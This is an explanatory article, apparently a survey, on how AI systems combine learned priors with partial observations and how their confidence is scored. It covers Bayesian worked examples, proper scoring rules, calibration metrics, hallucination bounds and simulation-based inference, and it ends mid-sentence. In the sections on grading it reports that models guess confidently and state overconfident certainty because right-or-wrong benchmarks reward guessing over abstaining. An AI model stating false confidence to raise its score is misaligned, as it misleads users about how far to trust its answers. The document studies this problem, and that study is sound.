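# Calibration of AI estimates of hidden quantities from partial observations

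## Hidden quantities, priors and calibration

People often ask AI systems to estimate values that the systems cannot observe, such as the average cholesterol of a group of patients, the town where someone took a photograph, or the mass of the object behind a noisy signal. Such a value is a hidden quantity, and input that gives some information about it but does not determine it is a partial observation. To make an estimate, the system combines the partial observation with expectations it acquired in training, which are called its learned prior. The estimate can be sensible and still wrong, so a user needs to know how far to trust it. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a system states and how often it is right. A system that says "90% sure" on a hundred occasions and is right on about ninety of them is calibrated at that level.

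The tools for studying calibration are older than the AI systems they are now applied to. Meteorologists developed ways to score stated probabilities because they needed to evaluate weather forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces this work to 1950, when Brier looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian statistics gives the method for combining a prior expectation with a measurement. The example of a parcel on a table can explain most of both methods.

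### A parcel and two photographs

Suppose a system estimates a parcel's weight from a photo. The prior is the distribution of weights for parcels of this sort, which we take to be normal (bell-shaped), with an average of 2 kg and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1 kg. The system gets a reading of 4 kg from the photo, and readings from photos this clear have an error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The likelihood is the probability of getting a 4 kg reading for each possible true weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over the parcel's weight given both the prior and the reading.

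When both curves are normal, the multiplication reduces to a weighted average. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, gives the full derivation. The weights are precisions, meaning one divided by the squared standard deviation. For a prior with mean m and standard deviation s, and a reading x with error e:

posterior precision = 1/s² + 1/e²

posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

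For the parcel, both precisions equal 1, so the mean is (2 + 4)/2 = 3 kg. The posterior precision is 2, so the standard deviation is 1/√2, or 0.71 kg. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which gives a 95% interval from 1.61 to 4.39 kg.

If the photo is instead dark and blurred, and again yields a reading of 4 kg but with an error of 3 kg, its precision is only 1/9. The posterior mean falls to (2 + 4/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 2.2 kg, the standard deviation is 0.95 kg, and the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 4.06 kg. The prior alone would have given 0.04 to 3.96 kg, so the photo has changed almost nothing. Murphy calls this pull towards the prior mean shrinkage. The estimate has shrunk nine tenths of the way from 4 kg back to 2 kg.

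Given that photo and those parcels, 2.2 kg is the best available estimate. But a system that reports 2.2 kg plus or minus 0.2 as its 95% range is overconfident, because the posterior puts only about 17% of its probability between 2.0 and 2.4 kg. Overconfidence means that stated certainty exceeds the observed rate of being right. Nobody could detect it here from the estimate alone, because a well-calibrated system would also give 2.2 kg.

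The same logic applies to questions with two possible answers, which are simplest to handle using odds. The prior gives a 16% probability that the parcel is heavier than 3 kg, or odds of about 0.19 to 1. The clear photo multiplies these odds by 5.3, which makes them about even, whereas the poor photo multiplies them by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses that form for models that read both text and images, adding a contribution from each source of evidence to the prior log-odds.

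Real systems do not come with a written prior, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour, which does look something like the parcel calculation. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine language models to estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations, then fitted the same precision-weighted average to the answers. In one line-length task, Llama-4 Maverick's estimates leaned towards the middle of the range, as people's do. A good fit proves little, because simply guessing near some anchor would produce the same lean. So Ma and colleagues also blurred the images and checked whether the weight on the prior increased, as the formula requires. Capable models often did give the prior more weight, though high accuracy did not guarantee it.

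*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a case closer to the poor photo. As the experimenters weakened the colour evidence in an image, the prior's pull on the answer grew in five of six models, from 6–12% of the neutral answer to 10–36%. But a Bayesian prediction built from each model's own prior and likelihood failed a calibration check. The pull therefore changes in the right direction, but it is unclear whether it changes by the right amount. The parcel arithmetic is best read as a standard to compare systems against, not as a description of what happens inside them.

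### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

These intervals reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and would disappear with more knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being estimated and would remain. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) link machine learning's interest in the distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements.

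More photos of the parcel separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If each clear photo has its own independent error of 1 kg, then after n photos the posterior variance (the squared standard deviation) of the weight is 1/(1 + n). This is 0.5 after one photo and 0.01 after ninety-nine, so the uncertainty about the weight is epistemic and shrinks toward zero. Murphy's formula for the variance of the next photo's reading adds the error variance of a single reading, which is always 1, to the remaining variance of the weight. The total is 1.5 after one photo and 1.01 after ninety-nine, and more photos can't bring it below 1.

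The line between the two depends on the question, however. Suppose identical sealed boxes differ in weight because of what is inside them. No photo of the outside can tell them apart, so for a system that has only photos, the difference is as good as random. Weighing the box removes the uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. Usage also varies. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, explains that machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. A user with one bad photo would instead want a better photo.

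An honest system should give a wide interval in either case. The distinction still matters, because looking for more evidence is worthwhile only if it would help.

### Accuracy, coverage and sharpness

Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the truth, and calibration is how well the stated uncertainty matches the errors observed. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about real statistics, grades the two separately because a point estimate doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty is appropriate.

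For intervals the usual check on calibration is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value:

coverage = (number of cases in which L ≤ y ≤ U) ÷ (number of cases)

where L and U are the ends of the interval and y is the truth. Stated 95% intervals should have coverage of about 95%. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, and one can measure it without knowing the truth at all. Neither is enough alone. A forecast with all its probability on a single point is perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated, as *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) observes. At the other end, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, mention the weather forecast that simply repeats the historical record for the date: calibrated by construction, and often too vague to be much use. They put the goal as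 maximum sharpness subject to calibration.

Imagine a long run of parcels whose weights really do follow the prior. Different ways of reporting would then perform as follows.

| What the system reports | Width of "95%" interval | Coverage | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only, 2 kg every time | 3.92 kg | 95% | 0.80 kg |
| Clear photo combined with prior | 2.77 kg | 95% | 0.56 kg |
| Poor photo combined with prior | 3.72 kg | 95% | 0.76 kg |
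| Poor photo, prior ignored | 11.76 kg | 95% | 2.39 kg |
| Poor photo combined with prior, always ± 0.2 kg | 0.40 kg | 17% | 0.76 kg |

The third and last rows have the same accuracy but very different calibration. The fourth row shows why a prior is useful. A system that ignored its prior would still be calibrated, but its interval for the parcel with the 4 kg reading would stretch from below zero to almost 10 kg. All of this assumes that the prior fits the parcels, and a learned prior can mislead when it doesn't.

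Measuring coverage also requires a fair number of cases. Chance alone moves the observed coverage of 95% intervals by about five percentage points either way when there are twenty intervals, and by about one point when there are five hundred.

### Scores that combine the two

Because coverage and sharpness pull against each other, statisticians grade them together. The Winkler interval score does this for an interval that claims a probability of 1 − α:

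score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each kilogram by which the interval misses the true weight adds 20 to the score. If the parcel weighs 4 kg, the interval from 1 to 3 kg scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22, while the interval from 0 to 5 kg contains the true weight and scores its width, 5. If the parcel weighs 2 kg, both intervals contain the true weight, and the narrower one scores better, with 2 against 5.

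The factor 2/α means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the interval she actually believes in. Suppose α = 0.1 and she raises the upper end slightly. The width grows by that amount, and if the truth lies above the interval, the penalty falls by twenty times that amount. Raising the upper end therefore improves her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of the truth lying above it is more than 1 in 20. Her best upper end leaves exactly 5% above it, and by the same reasoning her best lower end leaves 5% below it.

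A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Waghmare and Ziegel write the property as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S is the expected penalty, Q is what the forecaster believes and P is what she reports. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their signs are reversed.) Some plausible-looking rules are not proper. One that Gneiting and Raftery discuss adds the squared error to the stated variance. This rewards overconfidence, because the forecaster can always lower the second term by claiming no uncertainty.

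When a system reports a whole distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and 1{x ≥ y} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the truth. The score therefore measures the gap between the forecast's curve and the curve of someone who knew the answer. An equivalent form is easier to read:

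CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and E is the average. The score is the average distance between a draw and the true value y, minus half the average distance between two draws. It has the same units as the quantity, and for a single-point forecast it equals the absolute error. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery's closed form (with the sign flipped) is σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

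If the parcel in the poor photo weighs 3 kg, the honest posterior scores 0.48 kg, where lower is better. The overconfident report of 2.2 ± 0.2 kg scores 0.74 kg, barely better than the 0.80 kg for a bare "2.2 kg". If the parcel weighs exactly 2.2 kg, the overconfident report scores better, at 0.02 kg against 0.22 kg for the honest posterior. Averaged over all the weights that the posterior allows, however, the honest posterior scores better, at 0.54 kg against 0.70 kg.

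The logarithmic score, −log p(y), depends only on the probability density that the forecast placed on the truth, and it is much harsher. For the 3 kg parcel, the honest report scores 1.2 and the overconfident one 29.4. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) likewise notes that the log score penalises overconfidence severely, while CRPS treats over- and underconfidence much alike. The choice of score can therefore change which of two flawed systems looks better. Renda and colleagues report CRPS as their measure of calibration, but it also rises when an estimate is simply far from the truth.

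### Why one flat number can look calibrated

Many questions put to language models have answers that are either right or wrong, and the system attaches a single confidence to each. The Brier score is then the average of (p − y)², with p the stated probability and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The more common figure in this literature is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

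ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table compares three systems that each answer ten questions and get six right. Its last column gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

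| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first system has a perfect ECE, but its confidence only matches its average accuracy and doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Only the second system's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. This is a good reason to report several measures side by side, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does with ECE, Brier and AUROC. Flat confidence also occurs in real models, usually of the third kind. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct.

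### The forms that confidence takes

All these measures need a number to work on, and there are several places to get one.

A model can express its confidence in ordinary words, such as "I'm sure" or "I think". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments suggesting that models imitate how people use these phrases in the training text and do not track their own uncertainty. Evaluators also have to translate the phrases into probabilities before they can score them.

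A stated percentage avoids the translation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when a model has been trained on human ratings of its answers, its stated percentages can be better calibrated than its internal probabilities, which that training may distort. But asking for a number does not reliably prevent overconfidence. For a numerical quantity, the system can instead state an interval or a full distribution.

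A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) combines these probabilities into a geometric mean, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This is the probability of a particular wording. "2.2 kg" and "2,200 grams" are the same weight, but the model splits probability between them.

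The last source is the spread of repeated answers. One asks the same question many times and takes the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of six matching answers out of ten, for a confidence of 0.6. If the answers are numerical, their spread can also give an interval. The method needs no access to the model's internals, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives as one reason for its popularity. But consistent answers can still be wrong. A system that answered "2.2 kg" ten times out of ten from the poor photo would get a confidence of 1.0, even though the posterior extends nearly 1 kg on either side.

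A model's stated intervals can be calibrated differently from its token probabilities. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for order-of-magnitude estimates with 90% intervals. The stated intervals covered the truth 63% of the time, while ranges built from the model's token probabilities covered it 85% of the time. But the token-probability ranges had a worse Winkler score at the same 90% level, 33.3 against 27.9, because that score also penalizes wide ranges and large misses.

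## Why learned priors can produce confident errors

In the parcel examples, the system's intervals were calibrated because it had the right prior and the right figure for the photo's error. A system that lacks either one, or is calibrated only on average, can be confidently wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. A further problem for language models is that both their training and the usual way of grading them reward guessing.

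### Data that cannot separate two quantities

If a scale shows that two parcels weigh 6 kg together, they could weigh 4 and 2 kg, 2 and 4 kg, or any other pair of weights that adds up to 6 kg. Repeated weighing gives a more precise total but no information about the split. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, so the total is identifiable here but the individual weights are not.

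Bayes' rule shows what happens instead. The likelihood of any reading depends only on the total, so it is the same for both pairs and cancels when we compare them:

p(4, 2 | readings) ÷ p(2, 4 | readings) = p(4, 2) ÷ p(2, 4)

The posterior keeps whatever ratio the prior started with, after one weighing or after a million.

Suppose two systems both expect each parcel to weigh 2 kg. System A is unsure about the first parcel (a standard deviation of 1 kg) and fairly sure about the second (0.2 kg), while System B has these the other way round. The measured total is 6 kg, which is 2 kg more than both systems expected. Bayes' rule divides the surplus in proportion to the prior variances, 1 and 0.04. System A therefore estimates the first parcel at 3.92 kg, with a 95% interval from 3.54 to 4.31 kg, and System B estimates it at 2.08 kg, with an interval from 1.69 to 2.46 kg. Each system's two estimates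 add up to the measured total, but the intervals for the first parcel don't overlap, so at least one system is confidently wrong.

Weighing many more pairs of parcels wouldn't distinguish the two priors either, because both predict exactly the same distribution of totals, with a mean of 4 kg and a standard deviation of 1.02 kg. Only a different kind of data would help, such as the weight of one parcel alone. Photographs have a similar problem, since a large parcel far away can look the same as a small one nearby. If nothing in the photo indicates distance, any size the system reports depends on its prior.

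### Calibrated on average, wrong on every exception

Suppose that 95% of the animals in a large collection of pictures have four legs, and that a system answers "four, 95% sure" every time without using the picture. Its expected calibration error is zero because it is right 95% of the time, but it is 95% sure of a wrong answer for every animal that doesn't have four legs.

If half the animals in a test set are exceptions, the system is right 50% of the time. Its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.45, and its Brier score, where lower is better, rises from 0.05 to 0.45. The system hasn't changed, but it was calibrated for a mix of pictures with fewer exceptions.

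Overall interval coverage can hide the same failure. Suppose nine parcels in ten are ordinary. A system whose 95% intervals contain the true value for 99% of ordinary parcels but only 59% of unusual ones would still have 95% coverage overall.

Group calibration is a stricter requirement that stated probabilities match observed frequencies within each group as well as overall. But someone has to choose the groups, and group-by-group guarantees have limits. In the leg example, the important group is "animals without four legs", and a system can't place a picture in that group without answering the question. An evaluator can check that group separately because they already have the answers, which a user with a new picture doesn't have.

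### When following the prior is rational

A wrong answer on an exception doesn't prove that the system reasoned badly. Suppose an animal has either four or five legs, and the prior probability of five is 5%. The prior odds of five legs are 5 to 95, or about 0.053 to 1. A blurred picture shows something that is ten times more likely if the animal has five legs than if it has four. Multiplying the prior odds by ten gives 0.53 to 1, or a 34% probability of five legs. "Four" is still the best answer, but the system's confidence in it should fall from 95% to 66%.

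If the evidence is a hundred times more likely under five legs, the odds become 5.3 to 1 in favor of five, a probability of 84%. The best answer changes from four to five when the likelihood ratio passes 19, and a system needs a ratio of 361 to be 95% sure of five.

A system that answers "four" whenever the evidence favours five by ten to one is wrong about a third of the time, but it has no better policy. If it still answers "four" at a hundred to one, it is making a mistake by ignoring strong evidence. Answering "four, 95% sure" at ten to one is also a mistake, because the answer is reasonable but the stated certainty is too high.

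The right prior also depends on the setting. If half the pictures in a test are exceptions, the appropriate prior odds are even, and the same ten-to-one evidence gives five legs a probability of 91%. A system with no information about the test would reasonably keep using 5%. This makes experiments that measure failures on altered images harder to interpret, because an evaluator has to judge how strong the evidence in each image was. A sharp picture of an animal with five separate legs presumably favours five by far more than a hundred to one, so a sensible prior can't justify a wrong answer.

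### When more data makes the interval worse

A system's model is misspecified when it doesn't match the process that produced the data. Suppose a sensor's readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 kg, plus a constant bias of 1 kg upward. The system assumes there is no bias, averages n readings, and reports a 95% interval that extends 1.96/√n kg on either side of the average.

Averaging shrinks the random error but leaves the bias alone. Measured against the standard error of the average, which is 1/√n, a bias of 1 kg amounts to √n standard errors. The coverage is therefore

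coverage = Φ(1.96 − √n) − Φ(−1.96 − √n)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, as before.

| Readings | Half-width of "95%" interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 kg | 83% |
| 4 | 0.98 kg | 48% |
| 9 | 0.65 kg | 15% |
| 16 | 0.49 kg | 2% |
| 100 | 0.20 kg | nearly 0 |

After one reading, the interval is wide enough to make up for most of the bias, but after a hundred it is narrow and centered on a weight 1 kg too high. The earlier prior of 2 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg, which is correct, helps a little at first. Coverage with it is 89% after one reading and 57% after four, but still falls to nearly zero after a hundred.

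A constant bias doesn't affect how much the readings scatter, so the system can't detect it from the readings alone. To detect the bias, it would have to weigh an object of known weight. Repeated answers from a single language model can share a bias in the same way.

### Why predicting text leads to guessing

The best-known theory of confident errors in language models starts from how the models learn. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. They asked how often the model would produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if the corpus contained no errors. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, which follow no rule that a model could learn, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

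Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday comes up only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard way of judging how much a sample has missed, puts the chance that the next mention concerns someone new at 200/1,000, or 20%. A model that predicts text well therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that aren't in the corpus. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Only one of 365 possible birthdays is correct for each person, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

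Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Take a million documents, a once-seen share of 20%, perfect calibration and a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The rate is then at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or 19.3%.

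"Calibration" has an unusual meaning here. It compares how often a model generates statements with how often such statements occur in natural text. It doesn't involve any confidence that the model states. Probabilities that are well calibrated in this sense can lead to confident errors. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might reasonably give each date a probability of 1/365. But a sentence drawn from those probabilities names one date, is wrong 364 times out of 365, and doesn't show the reader how uncertain the model was.

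Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". They began by comparing generation with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are true ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do the task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V for the number of valid statements, the result is

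generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often text above the threshold appears in the model's output and how often it appears in the training distribution.

The proof has two cases, one for each side of the threshold. Each false statement above the threshold is a judging error that adds at most 1/(2E) to the judging error rate but at least 1/E to the generation error rate, which is where the factor of two comes from. True statements below the threshold are also judging errors. A calibrated model produces text below the threshold about as often as the training distribution does. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that output, so the rest must be false.

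For arbitrary facts, this approach gives a bound close to the earlier one. The formula in Kalai and colleagues' paper puts the error rate at 18% or more if calibration is perfect and 20% of the birthday facts in 100 million training examples appear exactly once. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to this minimum, so the bound couldn't be much higher.

Pretraining tends to produce the calibration that the argument requires. If δ weren't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the training loss, so further training could still improve a model flexible enough to make that change. Kalai and colleagues support this with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. Other researchers have proposed that the training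 loss can also explain mirages, in which a model describes an image it never received.

### Why right-or-wrong grading keeps it going

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading undermines this effort. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Under this scheme, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever some answer has a chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

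A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 3 points therefore makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. The proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

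In the peer-reviewed version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent.

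The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the safer version would rank lower on accuracy. With one point deducted for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the experimenters included the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

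The experiment shows that a safeguard of this kind lowers a model's accuracy ranking. It doesn't show that such rankings caused the models' tendency to guess, which would require training comparable models under different grading. The results also suggest that stating the penalty for an error isn't enough to prevent excessive guessing. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

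### What the argument assumes

Kalai and Vempala make several unrealistic assumptions: that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source, and that the model generates text without a prompt. They expect most departures from these assumptions to increase the error rate, since real training text contains falsehoods and real prompts may be unlike anything in it. The assumptions therefore do little to weaken a lower bound on that rate.

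The assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern is more important. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, formalize it by assuming that, after training, every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. They also note that many different sources of documents could have produced the same corpus, which makes the problem resemble the two parcels on the scale. The no-pattern assumption suits birthdays but describes many hidden quantities poorly. Average cholesterol is similar across related groups of patients, so a model that has never seen one group's figure can still make an informed estimate. The theory also counts an answer as either valid or false, whereas a cholesterol estimate can be slightly wrong and still useful. The bounds are therefore little help in judging how large a numerical error will be or how wide a well-calibrated interval should be.

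Once-seen facts also don't explain some well-known failures. Models have often invented references, though few references should be once-seen facts, because a book or article usually appears in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this failure to a different cause, that a neural network can be a poor way of storing such information. Their example is older models that predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model makes the same predictions after "was completely out of" whether "she lost it" or "he lost it" came before, so it must complete at least half of such sentences with the wrong pronoun, however much text it learns from.

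### Replies to the theory

Kalai and Vempala reject the idea that hallucination is unavoidable, though their paper's title suggests it. Their result applies to calibrated models, and further training can reduce hallucination by giving up some calibration. As a simple counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

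*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data, as the theory predicts. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate.

Das and Srivastava, however, show that losing calibration doesn't help by itself. If at most K statements are true and U statements are unseen, each unseen statement has at most a K/U chance of being true. On average, then, at least 1 − K/U of what a model produces beyond its training data is false. With a million true statements and a billion unseen ones, that bound is 99.9%, whether or not the model is calibrated. Within this framework, a model can avoid these errors completely only by producing nothing new. The database program avoids them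 because it never goes beyond its stored answers and rules.

The paper's experiment offers limited support for applying this to modern models. In simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, hallucination closely tracked innovation. But the judges decided only whether each output could be a review, which is a much weaker test than checking whether a statement is true.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that a suitable algorithm with enough good data can make hallucinations as rare as one likes. It responds to a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues, summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can be right on every possible input. An error may hardly matter if the input that causes it almost never comes up. But the proof holds whether or not anyone could actually assemble that much good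 data. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, so a bigger corpus may not help much with those facts.

There is also evidence that models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. The same survey of explanations in *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, because a model whose only objective is to predict text would produce falsehoods even if it could recognise them. Abstention therefore looks achievable if training and grading reward it.

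### How often the conditions hold

All of these calculations start from the facts a user would most like to know. The leg example starts from the share of exceptions and the sensor example from the size of the bias, and neither shows what those figures are for a deployed system. The language-model bounds depend on the share of facts that appear once in training, and Das and Srivastava note that outsiders rarely have access to the training data of commercial models.

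Measured rates also vary far more than the theory suggests. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, experimenters gave 57 language models the names of invented microbe species and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models still classified the invented species in 34% of about 11,400 responses. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. No model could have learned about the invented species in training, so most of the difference presumably comes from how developers built and trained each model.

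## Scientific estimators tested against known answers

The examples so far used invented priors and biases, because nobody knows the true ones for a deployed system. Scientific simulators avoid this problem. A simulator is a program that takes values for some hidden quantities, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, and generates the data an instrument would record. An experimenter who chose the masses knows the right answer, so she can generate thousands of test cases and count how often an estimator's intervals contain the true values. Researchers test image reconstruction in a similar way, by discarding most of the measurements from a complete medical scan and comparing the image a network rebuilds with the original.

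### How a network learns a posterior

Simulators are easy to run forwards and hard to run backwards. Bayes' rule needs the likelihood, and for a simulator with thousands of random steps, that means adding up the probability of every sequence of events that could have produced the data. Simulation-based inference avoids this sum by learning from examples. Its most direct form, neural posterior estimation, has five steps:

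1. Draw values of the hidden quantities from a prior.
2. Run the simulator with those values to produce data.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Train a neural network that takes the data as input and outputs a probability distribution over the hidden quantities. Training raises the density that the network gives to the values that actually produced each data set.
5. Give the trained network the real observation and read off the posterior.

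Step 4 uses the logarithmic score, which is proper, so a flexible enough network with unlimited simulations and perfect training would reach the true posterior. Suppose we draw parcel weights from the earlier prior and add the clear photo's random error to each to get a reading. Given a reading of 4 kg, a network trained on enough of these pairs of weights and readings would return the same answer as the formula, 3 kg with a standard deviation of 0.71 kg. The learned prior is also known, because the researcher chose it in step 1.

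Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier instead. The classifier receives a weight and a reading and estimates the probability d that they came from the same simulation and not from two different ones. If matched and mismatched pairs are equally common, a perfect classifier satisfies

posterior density ÷ prior density = d ÷ (1 − d)

For a weight of 3 kg and a reading of 4 kg, the posterior density is 0.56 and the prior density is 0.24, so d would be 0.70. Multiplying the prior by the ratio gives the posterior. A network can also learn the likelihood, which a sampling algorithm then combines with the prior. Approximate Bayesian computation, an older method, needs no network. It runs many simulations and keeps the parameter values whose simulated data look most like the real observation.

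Some of these methods are amortized, meaning a single trained network can handle any observation. Sequential methods work on one observation at a time. They run a batch of simulations, form a rough posterior, and draw the next batch of parameters from it, which concentrates computation on plausible values.

### Testing the posterior

To test an estimator, the experimenter draws new parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and uses the estimator to compute a region for each data set, for example a 95% region. This is usually the smallest region that holds 95% of the estimated posterior. Researchers call the share of these regions that contain the true parameters the expected coverage. If a network gave the right mean for every parcel but half the right standard deviation, its 95% intervals would contain the true weight only 67% of the time.

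Simulation-based calibration tests the same thing with ranks. For each simulated data set, the experimenter draws samples from the estimated posterior and counts how many are smaller than the true value, which gives the true value's rank. If the posterior is correct, the true value is one more draw from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. An overconfident estimator produces too many extreme ranks. If the estimated posterior had half the right standard deviation, 26% of true weights would fall in its lowest tenth and another 26% in its highest tenth.

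An estimator can pass both tests without learning anything, because repeating the prior gives correct coverage, as it did for the parcels. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports how much density the estimate places on the true values. For the parcels, the average log density at the true weight is −1.42 for the prior and −1.07 for the correct posterior. The difference of 0.35 is the information a clear photo provides.

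Coverage is also an average over all the simulated data sets, so it doesn't guarantee that the posterior is right for the one observation a scientist cares about. Similarly, the system that always answered "four legs" was well calibrated overall but could still be wrong in a particular case.

### Every algorithm was overconfident somewhere

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran the largest early test in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*. They argued that science needs a standard other than closeness to the true posterior. Physicists often use intervals to rule values out. An interval that is too narrow can exclude the truth and misdirect research, whereas one that is too wide only fails to exclude some wrong values. Yet a measure of closeness can score both the same. In one of their illustrations, a classifier could distinguish an overconfident approximation and an underconfident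 one from the true posterior equally well.

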